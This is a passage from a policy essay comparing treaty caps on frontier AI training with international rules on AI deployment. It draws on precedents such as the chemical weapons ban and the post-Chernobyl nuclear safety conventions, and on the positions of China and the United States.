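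Defenders of a training-only regime can reply that these comparisons set a demanding rule on training against rules on use that are very easy to accept. Few governments openly defend the right to let a machine start a nuclear war, but they do defend their right to decide which crimes justify facial recognition, how officials may use software to refuse welfare claims, and what a chatbot may say about the government. A general treaty on deployment would interfere with such decisions in every member country, including the large majority that will never host a frontier training run, while a cap on training would directly affect only a few countries.

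The older treaties support this reply. Governments kept domestic policing out of the ban on chemical weapons, excluded police aircraft from the Chicago Convention, and made the Council of Europe's duties so general that each country could interpret them for itself. China has also preferred a forum where every government has a vote, and in 2024 its State Council said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A text on speech or policing that satisfied every UN member would probably contain very little.

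But the reply works only against broad rules on deployment. The narrow list of deployment decisions that could do grave harm abroad includes nothing about welfare offices or political opinions. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding verification later. Such a ban is a rule about use, and Washington and Beijing would probably find it easier to sign than any cap on training. Rules on publishing weights would be harder to agree on, because China promotes open models as a way to share the technology.

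Either government could change its mind after a serious accident, though perhaps only on some subjects. After Chernobyl, states took five months to agree on a duty to warn one another and eight years to agree on general duties for running reactors safely.
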